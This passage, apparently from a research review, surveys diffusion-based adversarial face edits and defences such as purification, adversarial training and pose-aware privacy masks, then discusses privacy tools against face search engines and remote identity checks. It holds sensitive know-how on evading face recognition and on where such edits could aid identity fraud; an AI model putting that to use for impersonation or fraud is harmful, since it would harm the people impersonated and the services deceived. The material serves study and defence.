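The two sets of numbers may be close. If the 36.6-point gain applies to LFW at strength 6, DiffPure raised the ResNet's robust accuracy from 33.8% to 70.4%. About 30% of the faces would still have evaded recognition, compared with Le and Carlsson's 35%. Both papers found that GAN edits survived purification better than DiffPrivate's did. StyleAdv kept 60% protection, although it had done worse than DiffPrivate under every filter.

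DiffProtect's resistance is harder to judge because the purification was so weak. A strength of 0.0075 presumably means that DiffPure went less than 1% of the way towards pure noise. On the usual noise schedule, that would typically shift each pixel by about 5 steps out of 255, while the noise attacks in the same comparison could change a pixel by up to 16. Liu and colleagues argue that DiffProtect survives because it makes meaningful changes to the face, which is plausible. To test this properly, they would have to increase the strength until DiffPure began to harm ordinary photographs.

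DiffPrivate's Perturb mode, like Salar and colleagues' method, tunes the embedding of the empty prompt, which may help faint adversarial patterns survive denoising. The defender's diffusion model lacks this tuning, so it may remove those patterns, which could explain DiffPrivate's poor result. Salar and colleagues never ran DiffPure on their own finished images.

BoundStyle's coarse edits probably survive DiffPure almost intact. But DiffPure also redraws skin, eyes and hair, and loses some detail that would have helped the recogniser. That would explain why purifying the images made recognition slightly worse.

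### DiffPure against an aware attacker

None of these three papers tested DiffPure against an attacker who had included it in the optimisation. Experience with other images suggests that it would perform worse against such an attacker. The original DiffPure paper reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) says that later researchers tested diffusion purifiers more thoroughly and found that such gains had been overestimated.

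An attacker who knows about the purifier has to compute the gradient through dozens of denoising steps, which is difficult, and early tests used approximations to save memory. A poor approximation weakens the attack and makes the defence look stronger than it is. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a different purifier, concludes that even the attacks designed to adapt to DiffPure had been insufficient. The purifier's random noise also hinders the attack, because a change that survives one run may fail in the next.

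DiffPure is also slow because it runs a large network many times for every photograph, which *ADBM* describes as a major obstacle to practical use. Using fewer denoising steps would make it faster, but in *ADBM*'s tests this substantially reduced both clean and robust accuracy with a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step. With the DDIM sampler, it had little effect on robustness.

A company that knows which editing method people use can go further than general-purpose cleaning by training a network to reverse it. Le and Carlsson acknowledge that DiffPrivate, like other adversarial methods, is relatively vulnerable to this. For stronger protection against reversal, they recommend anonymisation tools such as StyleID, which also hide the face from human viewers.

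### Evidence that DiffPrivate uses fine detail

The filter results are one reason Shapira and colleagues think DiffPrivate relies partly on changes too fine for people to notice. If JPEG compression or feature squeezing restores a match while leaving the visible edit in place, that edit alone wasn't enough to prevent the match.

They also measured how coarse the changes are. They subtracted each original photograph from its altered version and used a Fourier transform to split the difference, $\Delta$, into wave patterns. Let $k$ be a pattern's frequency, roughly the number of times it repeats across the picture. The share of the change finer than a frequency $r$ is

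$$E(r) = \frac{\sum_{\lVert k\rVert>r}|\hat\Delta(k)|^2}{\sum_k|\hat\Delta(k)|^2}$$

For BoundStyle, more than 90% of the change lies below a frequency of about 15. For DiffPrivate, the same share lies below about 30. In a picture 256 pixels wide, these limits correspond to patterns that repeat roughly every 17 and every 9 pixels.

DiffPrivate's changes are therefore finer, but most are still much coarser than single-pixel noise. This analysis is weak evidence by itself because it measures the size of the fine changes, not whether they fool the recogniser. Some of the fine detail could be harmless error from rebuilding the photograph with Stable Diffusion.

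In the third test, Shapira and colleagues trained two versions of a ResNet recogniser, one of them also on pixel noise. The noise training raised robust accuracy against DiffPrivate on LFW from 79.6% to 86.6% at strength 4, from 46.3% to 54.2% at strength 5, and from 38.0% to 47.2% at strength 6. Against BoundStyle, it raised or lowered robust accuracy by about one percentage point.

A recogniser trained to ignore pixel noise is thus harder for DiffPrivate to fool, even when the attacker knows the new recogniser. Together with the filter tests, this is good evidence that fine changes account for part of the attack's success. They clearly don't account for all of it, since more than half the faces at strength 6 still fooled the noise-trained recogniser.

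### How StyleAT trains a recogniser

Those two recognisers came from experiments with StyleAT, the defence that Shapira and colleagues built BoundStyle for. StyleAT is a form of adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images labelled with the correct identity. It doesn't slow recognition, because all the extra computation happens during training.

Training on DiffPrivate's images would take a very long time. DiffPrivate took 79 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 8.3 seconds for BoundStyle. StyleAT's training set has 52,269 pairs of photographs, and training passes through it eight times. Making one DiffPrivate image per pair on every pass would take about 380 days on one card. StyleAT saves more time by running BoundStyle for 3 rounds instead of the usual 30. At the highest strength, even this short attack lowered an undefended ResNet's accuracy on LFW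 from 99.1% to 51.2%, while the full attack lowered it to 39.5%.

The training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{semantic}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{pixel}}, \qquad \lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3=1$$

The first uses ordinary photographs and preserves normal accuracy. The second uses faces edited with BoundStyle. The third adds pixel noise to those edited faces, because an attack like DiffPrivate may combine both kinds of change. The weights were 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 for ResNet, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for RepVGG, another convolutional network.

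Each loss has the triplet form that FaceNet used. With $a$ for the embedding of the photograph under attack, $p$ for another photograph of the same person and $n$ for one of a stranger, it is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \cos(n,a)-\cos(p,a)+\mu\bigr)$$

Suppose an edited face has a similarity of 0.35 to its owner and 0.30 to a stranger, and the margin $\mu$ is 0.20. The loss is 0.15, and training pushes the edited face towards its owner and away from the stranger until the gap between the two similarities reaches 0.20. The stranger is chosen after the edit and is always the one in the current batch most similar to the edited face, so the network trains on the most likely mistakes.

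### StyleAT's results

The difference between aware and unaware attackers is very large. These are the robust accuracies for RepVGG on LFW against DiffPrivate at strength 6:

| Defence | Attacker | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 38.0 |
| StyleAT | Aware | 50.0 |
| Feature squeezing | Unaware | 69.9 |
| StyleAT | Unaware | 88.9 |

StyleAT gains 50.9 points if the attacker made the images against the old recogniser, but only 12.0 points if the attacker can remake them against the new one.

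Part of the larger gain may come from changing the recogniser. Judging by the transfer scores, DiffPrivate's images fool an unseen, undefended recogniser on LFW only about 28% of the time, so switching to another ordinary network would by itself give a robust accuracy of around 72%. StyleAT does better than that, even though the images should transfer more easily to its network, which began as a copy of the one under attack. A useful control would be to fine-tune the same network on ordinary photographs alone and measure how much of the gain remains.

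The next table shows how RepVGG did against an aware attacker at different strengths.

| Attack and strength | LFW, no defence (%) | LFW, StyleAT (%) | VGG-Face, no defence (%) | VGG-Face, StyleAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPrivate, 3 | 96.3 | 98.6 | 53.5 | 62.6 |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 72.7 | 92.6 | 32.3 | 43.2 |
| DiffPrivate, 5 | 43.5 | 64.4 | 22.6 | 31.0 |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 38.0 | 50.0 | 17.4 | 20.6 |
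| BoundStyle, 1 | 92.6 | 97.2 | 80.8 | 89.1 |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 69.4 | 84.7 | 60.3 | 69.9 |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 40.5 | 54.3 | 32.0 | 35.7 |

StyleAT helps in every row and leaves accuracy on unaltered photographs about the same. But on VGG-Face at the highest strengths, roughly two thirds to four fifths of the altered faces still dodge recognition. People also struggled to recognise the faces at those strengths, so the middle rows are more relevant to edits that keep the person recognisable.

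StyleAT works against DiffPrivate without having been trained on it, as Shapira and colleagues stress, but much of the benefit comes from its pixel loss. For ResNet at strength 6 on LFW, robust accuracy was 33.8% with no defence, 38.0% with StyleAT minus its pixel loss, and 47.2% with all three losses. Training on noise therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gain, which suggests that training on BoundStyle's edits helps only modestly against DiffPrivate.

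Results for an older defence called DOA support the same point. DOA trains on adversarial patches and uses no generated edits, yet an aware attacker using DiffPrivate did about as badly against it as against StyleAT, with overlapping margins of error throughout. DOA did not help against BoundStyle at most strengths, and it sometimes lowered robust accuracy, by up to 6 points. StyleAT's clearest advantage is therefore against the kind of coarse edits used to train it.

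The tests used only 372 pairs in all, because attacking every recogniser at every setting took about one GPU-day per recogniser. The margins of error are up to about ±7 points on LFW and ±8 on VGG-Face. On LFW, the gains from StyleAT at moderate and high strengths are mostly larger than chance would explain. On VGG-Face, the margins with and without StyleAT overlap throughout, and the improvement there for ResNet at strength 6, from 17.4% to 18.1%, is one extra pair.

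The paper also reports its largest gains inconsistently. Its introduction gives 28.6 points against BoundStyle and 46.3 against DiffPrivate, while its results section gives 33.3 and 50.9, both for unaware attackers. The 50.9 figure matches the RepVGG result above.

Training one recogniser took about four days on eight graphics cards, or 32 GPU-days, and finding good settings required several runs. Preparing the training photographs for BoundStyle, which has to be done only once, took another nine GPU-days. A large provider could easily afford this, but would have to repeat the training whenever it changed its recogniser.

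StyleAT has no mathematical guarantee of robustness, so a new attack could undo its gains. Shapira and colleagues suggest seeking a guarantee by applying randomised smoothing to the latent code, which would base each decision on many randomly varied copies of the code. Such a guarantee would cover only edits up to a given size in one generator's latent space. Their tests covered only dodging, at a FAR of 1%. Robust accuracy would probably be lower at the stricter thresholds of a working system, and nobody has shown that StyleAT stops impersonation.

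### Detecting edited photographs

Shapira and colleagues explain why a detector for synthetic images can't replace a robust recogniser, even though a diffusion model has redrawn these photographs. Even a perfect detector would only show whether someone had generated or edited a picture, so a recogniser would still be needed to identify whose face it shows.

The right response to a flagged picture depends on the attack. Rejecting the picture stops an impersonator. But if a search company leaves flagged photographs out of its index, people who altered their pictures to avoid being found succeed. To find them, the company needs a recogniser that works on edited faces.

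Rejecting edited photographs also affects many people who aren't attacking anything, because beauty filters edit faces too. Suppose that out of 1,000 uploaded photographs, 200 have a beauty filter and one is adversarial. A perfect detector of editing would flag 201, of which 200 are harmless. To be useful for rejection, the detector would have to recognise adversarial edits in particular, which is much harder when a method such as DiffPrivate's Edit mode is designed to produce the same kinds of change as a beauty filter.

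Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work showing that detectors of generated images often do poorly on images from generators they haven't seen, and that an attacker with full access to a detector can evade it. A detector trained on one version of Stable Diffusion might therefore miss faces made with a newer model. An attacker who knows about the detector could also add its score to the optimisation, although each extra requirement leaves less freedom to fool the recogniser.

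Detectors remain largely untested on diffusion-made adversarial faces. The papers on DiffProtect, DiffPrivate, Salar and colleagues' method and StyleAT include no such test. Ahmadieh and Karimian argue that because DiffAttack edits the whole picture, it avoids the halos around a pasted face that simple artefact detection could pick up, but they report no results from any detector, filter, purifier or hardened recogniser. A fair test would need the same controls as a test with human viewers, plus photographs with popular beauty filters.

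## Use as privacy protection for published photographs

Companies such as Clearview AI and PimEyes have scraped billions of photographs from the web to build face search engines. A user uploads a picture of somebody and gets back other pictures of that person, with the pages they came from. The results can include social media accounts, private photographs and news reports, usually shown without the person's consent. Some countries have demanded that the companies delete their citizens' data, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Protego* that such demands are hard to enforce without international agreement.

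People can alter their photographs before posting them. Le and Carlsson designed DiffPrivate for social media users who don't want a search engine to link their profiles to a photograph that somebody else submits.

### Which photographs have to change

A search compares a query, the submitted photograph, with a gallery of stored photographs. *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides protection tools into those that alter gallery photographs and those that alter queries. But people who post a photograph can't know which it will become. A search engine may store it in a gallery and compare it with a snapshot that a stranger took in the street. Or a stalker may use a snapshot as the gallery and submit scraped photographs as queries to find more of the same person.

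Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the order of the two photographs, so what matters is whether neither, one or both are altered. The Protego experiments cover all three cases. Protego adds a faint noise pattern, specific to each person, to the face. The tests used photographs of 20 celebrities mixed with nearly 41,000 photographs of other people. Each search returned the $K$ most similar entries, where $K$ is the number of photographs of that celebrity in the gallery. Recall is the share of those entries that showed the right person.

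| Query | Celebrity's gallery photographs | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 71.68 |
| Unaltered | Altered | At most 1.05 |
| Altered | Unaltered | At most 1.05 |
| Altered | Altered | 18.09 |

Altering one side removes most matches, but the few that remain can still identify someone. One actor had 92 photographs in the gallery. At a recall of 18.09%, a search for him would return about 17 of them on average, and even at 1.05% it would return about one. A single correct result can identify him if it links to a page with his name.

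People can't edit the photographs that strangers take of them, so to evade face recognition in those pictures they have to change how their faces look in person. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes face paint meant for occasions such as lawful protests, but concedes that covering the face would usually be simpler and hide the wearer better.

### How one unaltered photograph undoes the protection

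A person with 20 photographs in a gallery is protected only if all 20 fail to match. If each has a 90% chance of failing to match, and the failures are independent, the chance that none matches is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. The failures probably aren't independent, because all the photographs show the same face and come from the same tool, so the real chance is between 12% and 90%. Adding one unaltered photograph that matches 99% of the time would bring that chance below 1%.

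Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) found in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that a single unaltered picture online was enough in practice to break the protection of two early tools, Fawkes and LowKey, even when the user had altered all the others. Friends also post pictures of the user, and most people had photographs on the web before any of these tools existed. A company could build its gallery from those older pictures alone.

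How much this matters depends on what the person wants to hide. If they want to stay unnamed in a stranger's snapshot, they are identified as soon as it matches one old photograph with their name. Someone who runs an anonymous account has a better chance of staying hidden, because the old photograph doesn't by itself lead to the altered pictures on that account.

### When altered photographs match each other

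That better chance depends on the searcher having only unaltered photographs. Fan and colleagues tested a method called DynTracker, in which the searcher starts with one picture of the target and compares scraped photographs with it. Whenever the recogniser finds a match, the searcher adds it to the gallery and searches again, so one matched altered photograph can help to find others. Against DynTracker, the make-up tool CLIP2Protect protected fewer than 20% of photographs.

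Fan and colleagues think the cause is that altered photographs of one person resemble each other too much, often because the tool steers them all towards the same picture of somebody else. The geometry supports them. Suppose two altered photographs each score 0.8 against the same target. Each embedding is then about 37 degrees from the target's, so the two are at most 74 degrees apart and score at least

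$$2 \times 0.8^2 - 1 = 0.28$$

against each other. That is already a match on IRSE50, whose threshold for aligned faces is 0.271 at a FAR of 1%. Fan and colleagues' own tool, DivTrackee, picks a different guide picture at random each time and penalises similarity to photographs it has already altered. They report that this raises protection against DynTracker by more than 40%.

Protego deals with the same problem during training. For a batch of altered photographs with unit-length embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, it builds a matrix of their similarities, $G_{ij} = e_i \cdot e_j$, and maximizes $\log \det G$. For two photographs with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$, which rises from 0.19 when $s$ is 0.9 to 0.96 when $s$ is 0.2, so training pushes the embeddings apart. Without this term, recall with both sides altered was 78.52%, worse than the 71.68% for people who had altered nothing,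 because the tool had in effect given every photograph of a person the same label.

Protego also aims to work when the head is turned. It stores its pattern on a flat map of the face, where each position always marks the same feature, such as the tip of the nose. For each new photograph, a separate network estimates the pose and expression, and the program bends the pattern to fit. This takes 93 milliseconds on a high-end gaming graphics card. The method suits video, where older patterns designed for a face looking straight ahead drift out of place. The pose adjustment mainly improves appearance, since it lowered recall only from 20.51% to 18.09%. Wang and colleagues presented Protego at CVPR 2026, a large computer-vision conference.

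These results may not carry over to a working search engine. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that Protego's test code crops faces to a detector's box without aligning them, a shortcut that has inflated protection rates for other noise methods. Protego also needed dozens of photographs to learn each pattern, 69 in that actor's case. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) describes a method that needs only one photograph, from which it generates synthetic pictures of the person and learns a reusable pattern. It counts a photograph as protected when someone else's gallery picture is closer to it than any of the owner's, but the owner could still come second in the results, where a person reading the list would see them.

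### Impersonation and the person used as the target

Someone hiding from a search engine needs to dodge, yet most papers on privacy tools report impersonation. Habit explains part of this. *ErasableMask* (2024), a paper on protection that can be removed later, notes that many earlier schemes aim at impersonation and adopts the same goal for that reason. In the DiffAIM paper, Wang and colleagues make impersonation part of their definition of effective protection. For searches, they require only that the altered face be more similar to the target than to the original photograph:

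$$\cos(f(x'), f(t)) > \cos(f(x'), f(x))$$

A face that scores 0.6 against the target and 0.5 against its owner meets this condition, even though 0.5 is above the 1% threshold of all four standard recognisers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* that a searcher could find the owner by looking at the top two results instead of only the first.

The target is often a real person who has not agreed to take part. Kwon and Zhang describe how someone could use such a tool to impersonate a chosen person and then break the law, so that face recognition identifies the wrong suspect. The tool could also cause harm without malice. Benchmarks use only four or five target faces, and an app with so few targets would disguise all its users as the same few people. If 100,000 users chose one target and half the edits worked, a search for that person could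 return photographs of 50,000 strangers.

Salar and colleagues use computer-generated targets from a public database of 100,000 such faces, which reduces this risk but can't remove it in a very large gallery. At a FAR of one in a million, a generated face would match about 1,000 of a billion photographs by chance, as would an ordinary stranger's face. But those matches would be spread over many people, and a malicious user couldn't choose them. Kwon and Zhang's method needs no target, which fits the user's goal better.

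### Why protection weakens over time

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' main objection applies even to someone who alters every photograph. Once a company has scraped a picture, the person can't alter that copy again, but the company can keep it for years and try each new recogniser on it. The protection fails if even one of them recognises the person. The company loses little by waiting, because faces change slowly enough that a system able to recognise someone at 20 can still do so at 30.

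They tested this on Fawkes, released in July 2020, and the tool from *LowKey* (2021). In each test, one of twenty celebrities stood in for the user. All of that person's posted photographs were altered, and the system had to identify the person in new, unaltered pictures. The first version of Fawkes fooled only the recogniser it had used as its surrogate. An updated version from April 2021 fooled its own new surrogate every time but failed against MagFace, a recogniser published the month before. LowKey fooled MagFace, but not a recogniser the researchers built from CLIP, a model that links pictures and text.

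Updating Fawkes did not protect photographs already online. The new version had fooled one recogniser every time, but when half of a user's photographs carried the old pattern and half the new one, that recogniser's error rate was only 6%, because the photographs with the older, weaker pattern were enough to identify the person.

A company can train a recogniser to defeat Fawkes and LowKey right away, because both tools are public. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran them on labelled photographs of other people and trained a recogniser on the results. Before this training, the tools caused error rates of 55% to 77%, compared with 8% for unprotected users. Afterwards, people who used the tools were no harder to recognise than anyone else. A separate detector found altered pictures with 99.8% precision and recall, so using a tool could itself attract attention.

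A more robust recogniser can be slightly less accurate on ordinary photographs, but the company can run its most accurate recogniser first and use the robust one only when the best match is weak. In the experiments, this kept accuracy on ordinary photographs as high as before. The researchers conclude that people need laws against invasive face recognition. They also worry that the tools do harm, because people who trust them may post photographs they would otherwise have kept private.

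The Protego paper argues that retraining on protected faces would be impractical for a large search engine, because someone would have to label them by hand. The 2021 experiment is good evidence against this. Protego's code is public too, so a company could learn patterns for celebrities whose photographs are already labeled. Retraining might work less well against Protego than it did against Fawkes, because each person's Protego pattern is different.

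Some evidence suggests that protection against commercial services has declined. In 2025, Wang and colleagues compared altered photographs with their originals on Amazon's service and Face++. Most pictures made with Fawkes, OPOM (another noise tool) and AMT-GAN still matched their originals. On Face++, so did all the example pictures they took from the papers on four other methods. They attribute this to updates to the services. That is plausible, but they had no older versions to compare, and several of these methods were designed to impersonate someone else, so some pictures may never have stopped matching the person they show.

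Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worked before anyone had used diffusion models for such attacks. A diffusion edit could protect a photograph for longer than noise if it changes features that every recogniser relies on, such as the shape of the jaw, but friends also recognise a face by those features. Fine changes that friends wouldn't notice are most likely to fail against a later recogniser, or against one trained to recognise faces despite such edits.

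### Replies to the objection

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues make one exception, for people who alter their appearance at the moment of recognition, for example with face paint. The company then has to commit to a recogniser first, and people can adapt to it. Le and Carlsson class DiffPrivate with attacks made at the time of recognition and call altering galleries impractical for individuals. But a photograph on social media can't be changed after a company scrapes it, whether it ends up as a query or in a gallery.

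*AuraMask*, the 2026 paper on photo filters, accepts that the tools can't guarantee protection but argues that this is the wrong standard for people with far less power than the companies and governments watching them. An altered photograph may delay identification, help protect someone posting under a pseudonym, and serve as a protest. A filter that looks ordinary also lets users say they simply liked it. This seems a reasonable defence against automatic searches of millions of faces, but a weaker one for someone an investigator is actively looking for. It also depends on telling users plainly what the tool can't do.

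The PerceptFace method, from *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, instead gives the face a new identity. Ordinary noise tools limit the visible change and then push the embedding as far as they can, whereas PerceptFace requires the similarity to the original to fall below a threshold and then makes the face look as much like its owner as possible. The researchers expect friends to recognise the person from hair, clothes, build and the occasion. If the new face really has a different identity, a better recogniser should also find that it doesn't match the owner. But PerceptFace judges identity with ArcFace, a current recogniser, and a later one might still detect traces of the owner in the remaining resemblance.

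### What people want from a filter

People downloaded Fawkes nearly a million times, according to *AuraMask*, but few use such tools regularly. One reason is that the tools leave visible flaws in pictures that people post partly to look good. *AuraMask* therefore trains networks to imitate popular Instagram filters while disrupting recognition. The networks don't use diffusion, and a filter takes one to three seconds to apply.

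In an online survey run twice, with 315 different people each time, each person saw an original photograph beside a second copy and rated how acceptable the copy was. The copy was either unchanged or altered with Fawkes, LowKey or one of four AuraMask filters. A black-and-white AuraMask filter called Moon scored significantly higher than Fawkes and LowKey in both rounds. The other three filters were less consistent, and none of them clearly beat LowKey in the second round. Moon changed the picture most and LowKey changed it least, so people don't seem to value edits for being hard to see.

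Participants also chose up to three favourites from twelve AuraMask filters, along with Fawkes and LowKey. Most of the AuraMask filters were more popular than both older tools, but two, 1977 and Sierra, were less popular. Whether people like a visible filter evidently depends on its style.

However, the participants saw a version of the filters that gives little protection. The team had trained it against ArcFace alone. A second version, trained against ArcFace and VGGFace2, works much better but can distort the nose or leave ghostly shapes around the head, so they left it out of the survey. These are the shares of altered photographs that still matched their originals:

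| Tool | ArcFace (%) | VGGFace2 (%) | FaceNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, as shown in the survey | 0.8 | 99.6 | 87.4 |
| Moon, stronger version | 1.1 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| LowKey | 97.4 | 97.0 | 47.0 |
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 86.4 | 99.7 | 51.9 |

The survey therefore shows that people like the look of the weak version, but the team didn't ask them about the strong one. Participants also judged pictures of strangers, and might be pickier about their own. The strong version had a large lead over LowKey, but the two were about equally effective when the team compared different photographs of the same person.

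AuraMask filters lost much of their protection when both photographs carried the same filter, which is the problem Protego was built to solve. Mixing filters kept more of the protection. The AuraMask paper suggests that users could switch between many filters, but says the security of this idea still needs testing.

### Protection that its owner can reverse

Some tools let the owner undo the change. Chow, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition*, made each user's noise pattern double as a key, which the user can give to a service that they want to recognise them. In Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Invertible Threat*, the pattern depends on the photograph $x$, a secret key $k$ and a random code $m$:

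$$z = x + \alpha\,\Delta(x, k, m)$$

$z$ is the picture that the user posts, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. One network learns to restore the photograph with the key. Another simulates an attacker by trying to restore it without the key, while the protecting network learns to make that difficult. A decoder can also read the random code from the posted picture, and a mismatch suggests that someone has tampered with the picture.

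Zhang and colleagues designed the method after finding that restoration networks, and to a lesser extent the diffusion purifier DiffPure, could weaken an existing tool, Chameleon. Their method prevented a correct match in 95.9% of cases on average, across ten people and eight previously unseen recognisers. The test was small, since the percentages are consistent with only 10 to 16 photographs per person. They say that they have no cryptographic guarantee and have shown resistance only to the attacks they tried. A company could still train a better restoration network later and apply it to photographs it already holds.

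Reversal is more useful when only the posted copy survives, or when a trusted service needs to recognise the person, than when someone has kept the original photograph. This method adds noise that can be subtracted later. A diffusion edit would be harder to reverse, because the model redraws the photograph and leaves no separate pattern to subtract.

### Tools in use

Wang and colleagues, who developed PerceptFace, wrote in 2025 that Fawkes had public software but most methods were still research prototypes. LowKey has offered a web tool, and PerceptFace has a public programming interface. None of these three tools uses a diffusion model. Le and Carlsson left for future work the questions of whether people want a system like DiffPrivate and what they would expect from it.

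Evidence of real-world benefit is also missing for the older tools. Download counts reflect interest in the tools but don't measure whether they protected anyone. The experiments with Fawkes, LowKey, Protego and AuraMask all used existing photo collections, and none shows that altering a picture has kept anyone out of PimEyes or Clearview AI search results.

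## Use against remote identity checks

Someone who opens a bank account or applies for a visa from home usually photographs an identity document with a phone and then takes a selfie. The service checks whether the document is genuine and whether it belongs to the person holding the phone. An adversarial face could help a fraudster pass the second check, but the service runs several others alongside it.

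### The layers of a check

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set requirements for each layer. They apply to services that US federal agencies use, and private companies can adopt them too.

The document check looks for signs of forgery, compares the barcode or machine-readable strip with the printed text, and confirms that a physical document is in front of the camera. Many passports also have a chip with a digitally signed copy of the portrait, which is much harder to forge than the printed one.

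Next, a recogniser compares the selfie with the portrait. The liveness check, called presentation attack detection in standards, tests whether the camera is pointed at a living person or at something like a photograph, screen or mask.

A fourth layer protects the path from the camera to the server. In an injection attack, a fraudster inserts prepared pictures or video into that path, bypassing the camera. Services must look for evidence that what they receive came from a real camera, and for signs of tampering.

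Finally, staff and software review the application as a whole. They might detect many applications from one device, or a phone number that recently moved to a new owner. The service also has to notify the applicant at a validated postal address or phone number, which gives a victim of identity theft a chance to object.

| Layer | NIST's limit |
|---|---|
| Document check | Accepts at most 10% of forged documents and rejects at most 10% of genuine ones |
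| Face comparison | At most 1 false match in 10,000 and 1 missed match in 100 |
| Liveness check | Accepts fewer than 7% of impostor attacks |
| Camera channel | No numerical limit |
| Human and risk review | No numerical limit |

If document and liveness checks made errors independently and stayed within their error limits, a fraudster with a forged document and a fake face would pass both at most 0.7% of the time. At that rate, a hundred attempts would have about a 50% chance of at least one success. NIST therefore recommends watching for bursts of similar applications.

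### Where an adversarial face fits

An adversarial face affects the face comparison. A selfie made to impersonate someone could match the portrait on that person's stolen document, but it would still have to pass the liveness check and the controls on the camera channel.

Dodging could also matter, because some services search each new applicant's face against their existing customers to find people who have enrolled under several names. An image altered so that it no longer matches its owner could evade this search. NIST allows these searches to produce a false match at most once in 1,000, and staff must review a match before the service turns anyone away.

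Looking natural helps a fraudster less than it helps someone protecting their privacy. An adversarial face is meant to still look like the person photographed, so a human reviewer would see a selfie that doesn't look like the ID portrait. A face swap, by contrast, makes the fraudster look like the victim to both people and machines. Adversarial faces would therefore be most useful to fraudsters in checks that no person reviews.

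### Why a result on a file does not carry over to a camera

In the laboratory tests, researchers give the altered file straight to the recogniser. When a remote identity check uses a live camera, an attacker would have to show the picture to the camera and pass the liveness check, or inject the file into the video feed and get past the channel controls. Either defence can stop the picture without detecting the adversarial edit.

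Rephotographing a picture also changes its pixels, which can ruin a noise attack, as Parlayıcı and colleagues showed with a half-pixel shift. That shift barely weakened DiffAM's make-up, so diffusion edits might survive a camera better than noise does. However, a camera also changes the lighting, focus and angle, and a check may use several frames, so an edit optimised for one picture may not work in the next.

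Shapira and colleagues exclude physical re-capture from their study of attacks on face recognisers, but they name electronic know-your-customer checks, which banks use to identify new customers, as a setting where someone could alter an image to impersonate another person. They argue that people could in principle make some of the edits physically, for example with make-up or a change of pose, and that digital success rates are an upper limit on how often the physical versions would succeed.

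That limit applies only to copying the same edit onto a real face. An attack designed from the start to work on camera could do better, as Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues showed with printed glasses. A service that accepts uploaded selfies also loses most of the protection of live capture.

### A hundred times fewer false matches

Most papers on adversarial faces set the recogniser to a FAR of 1%, while NIST requires 0.01% (1 in 10,000). According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, this replaced an earlier requirement of 0.1% (1 in 1,000), which was already ten times stricter than the papers' setting.

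How much the threshold rises depends on how strangers' scores are distributed. Suppose the scores from IRSE50, one of the four standard laboratory recognisers, follow a bell curve centred on zero. Its threshold for aligned faces would rise from 0.271 at a FAR of 1% to about 0.43 at 0.01%. A face that scored 0.35 against its target would then count as a successful impersonation in most papers but fail the identity check.

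The 85.90% average success rate that Ahmadieh and Karimian report for ADV-TGD is therefore not the chance of passing such a check, even at the comparison layer. Converting it to that chance requires the individual scores, because the successful faces might all score just above the old threshold or far above it.

A service can't keep raising its threshold to stop attacks, because it is allowed to miss at most 1 in 100 genuine matches. NIST also requires error rates for each demographic group to be no more than 25% worse than the overall rate. This limits what an attacker could gain by choosing a victim from a group that the recogniser handles poorly.

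### Documented fraud

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, and its alert on deepfakes describes a rise in reports involving them from 2023 onwards (FinCEN, 2024). Criminals had altered or generated pictures for driving licences and passports, opened accounts under false identities, and used the accounts to launder money from other frauds. Banks often discovered the fakes when they rechecked the documents used to open the accounts. An image search sometimes leads investigators to an online gallery of generated faces.

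*Remote Identity Proofing* (2022), a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, identifies four main attacks on the face check: photographs, replayed videos, three-dimensional masks and deepfakes. *Remote ID Proofing Good Practices* (2024), also by ENISA, treats injection attacks separately from attacks shown to the camera. The people ENISA surveyed considered deepfakes and injection the hardest biometric attacks to counter, according to PYMNTS. Their answers are evidence of what practitioners worry about, but they don't measure how often the attacks succeed.

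In *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, Prince draws on government records to describe attacks on the Australian visa app. Many were simple and needed only everyday tools. In most cases, officials suspected travel or immigration agents paid to handle clients' applications, so the person named in the application may often have been the real traveller. Some more sophisticated submissions seemed to blend a traveller's face into another person's picture. These showed signs of generative AI, but Prince says the department couldn't be certain without knowing how they were made.

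SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (August 2026) reported the arrest of a man in Spain. Police accuse him of trying 38 times to impersonate 30 people and obtain digital certificates, which can be used for legally recognised signatures. His face-changing software briefly failed during a video check and exposed his own face.

Disrupts' *Fintech built its front door around a face* reports a claim by the founder of the security company Cyberette that a fraudster used deepfakes to open 46 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. This is weaker evidence than a court record or a statement from the bank.

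Figures from companies that sell identity checks are also hard to interpret. Entrust's deepfake detections rose by 165% in a year, according to CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026). Attacks may not have risen at the same rate. Entrust may have checked more people or improved its detector, and it can't count the fakes it missed.

### How these attacks differ from adversarial faces

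These reports mostly concern face swaps, generated pictures and forged documents. The techniques differ in what people and recognisers find in the picture:

| Technique | What people see | Whom the recogniser matches |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap | The victim | The victim |
| Face morph | A face that resembles two people | Both people |
| Adversarial face, impersonation | The sitter | The target |
| Adversarial face, dodging | The sitter | Not the sitter |

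Injection is a way of delivering a picture, so attackers can use it with any of these. Readers therefore can't tell from a news report of an injection attack whether anyone optimised the face to fool a recogniser.

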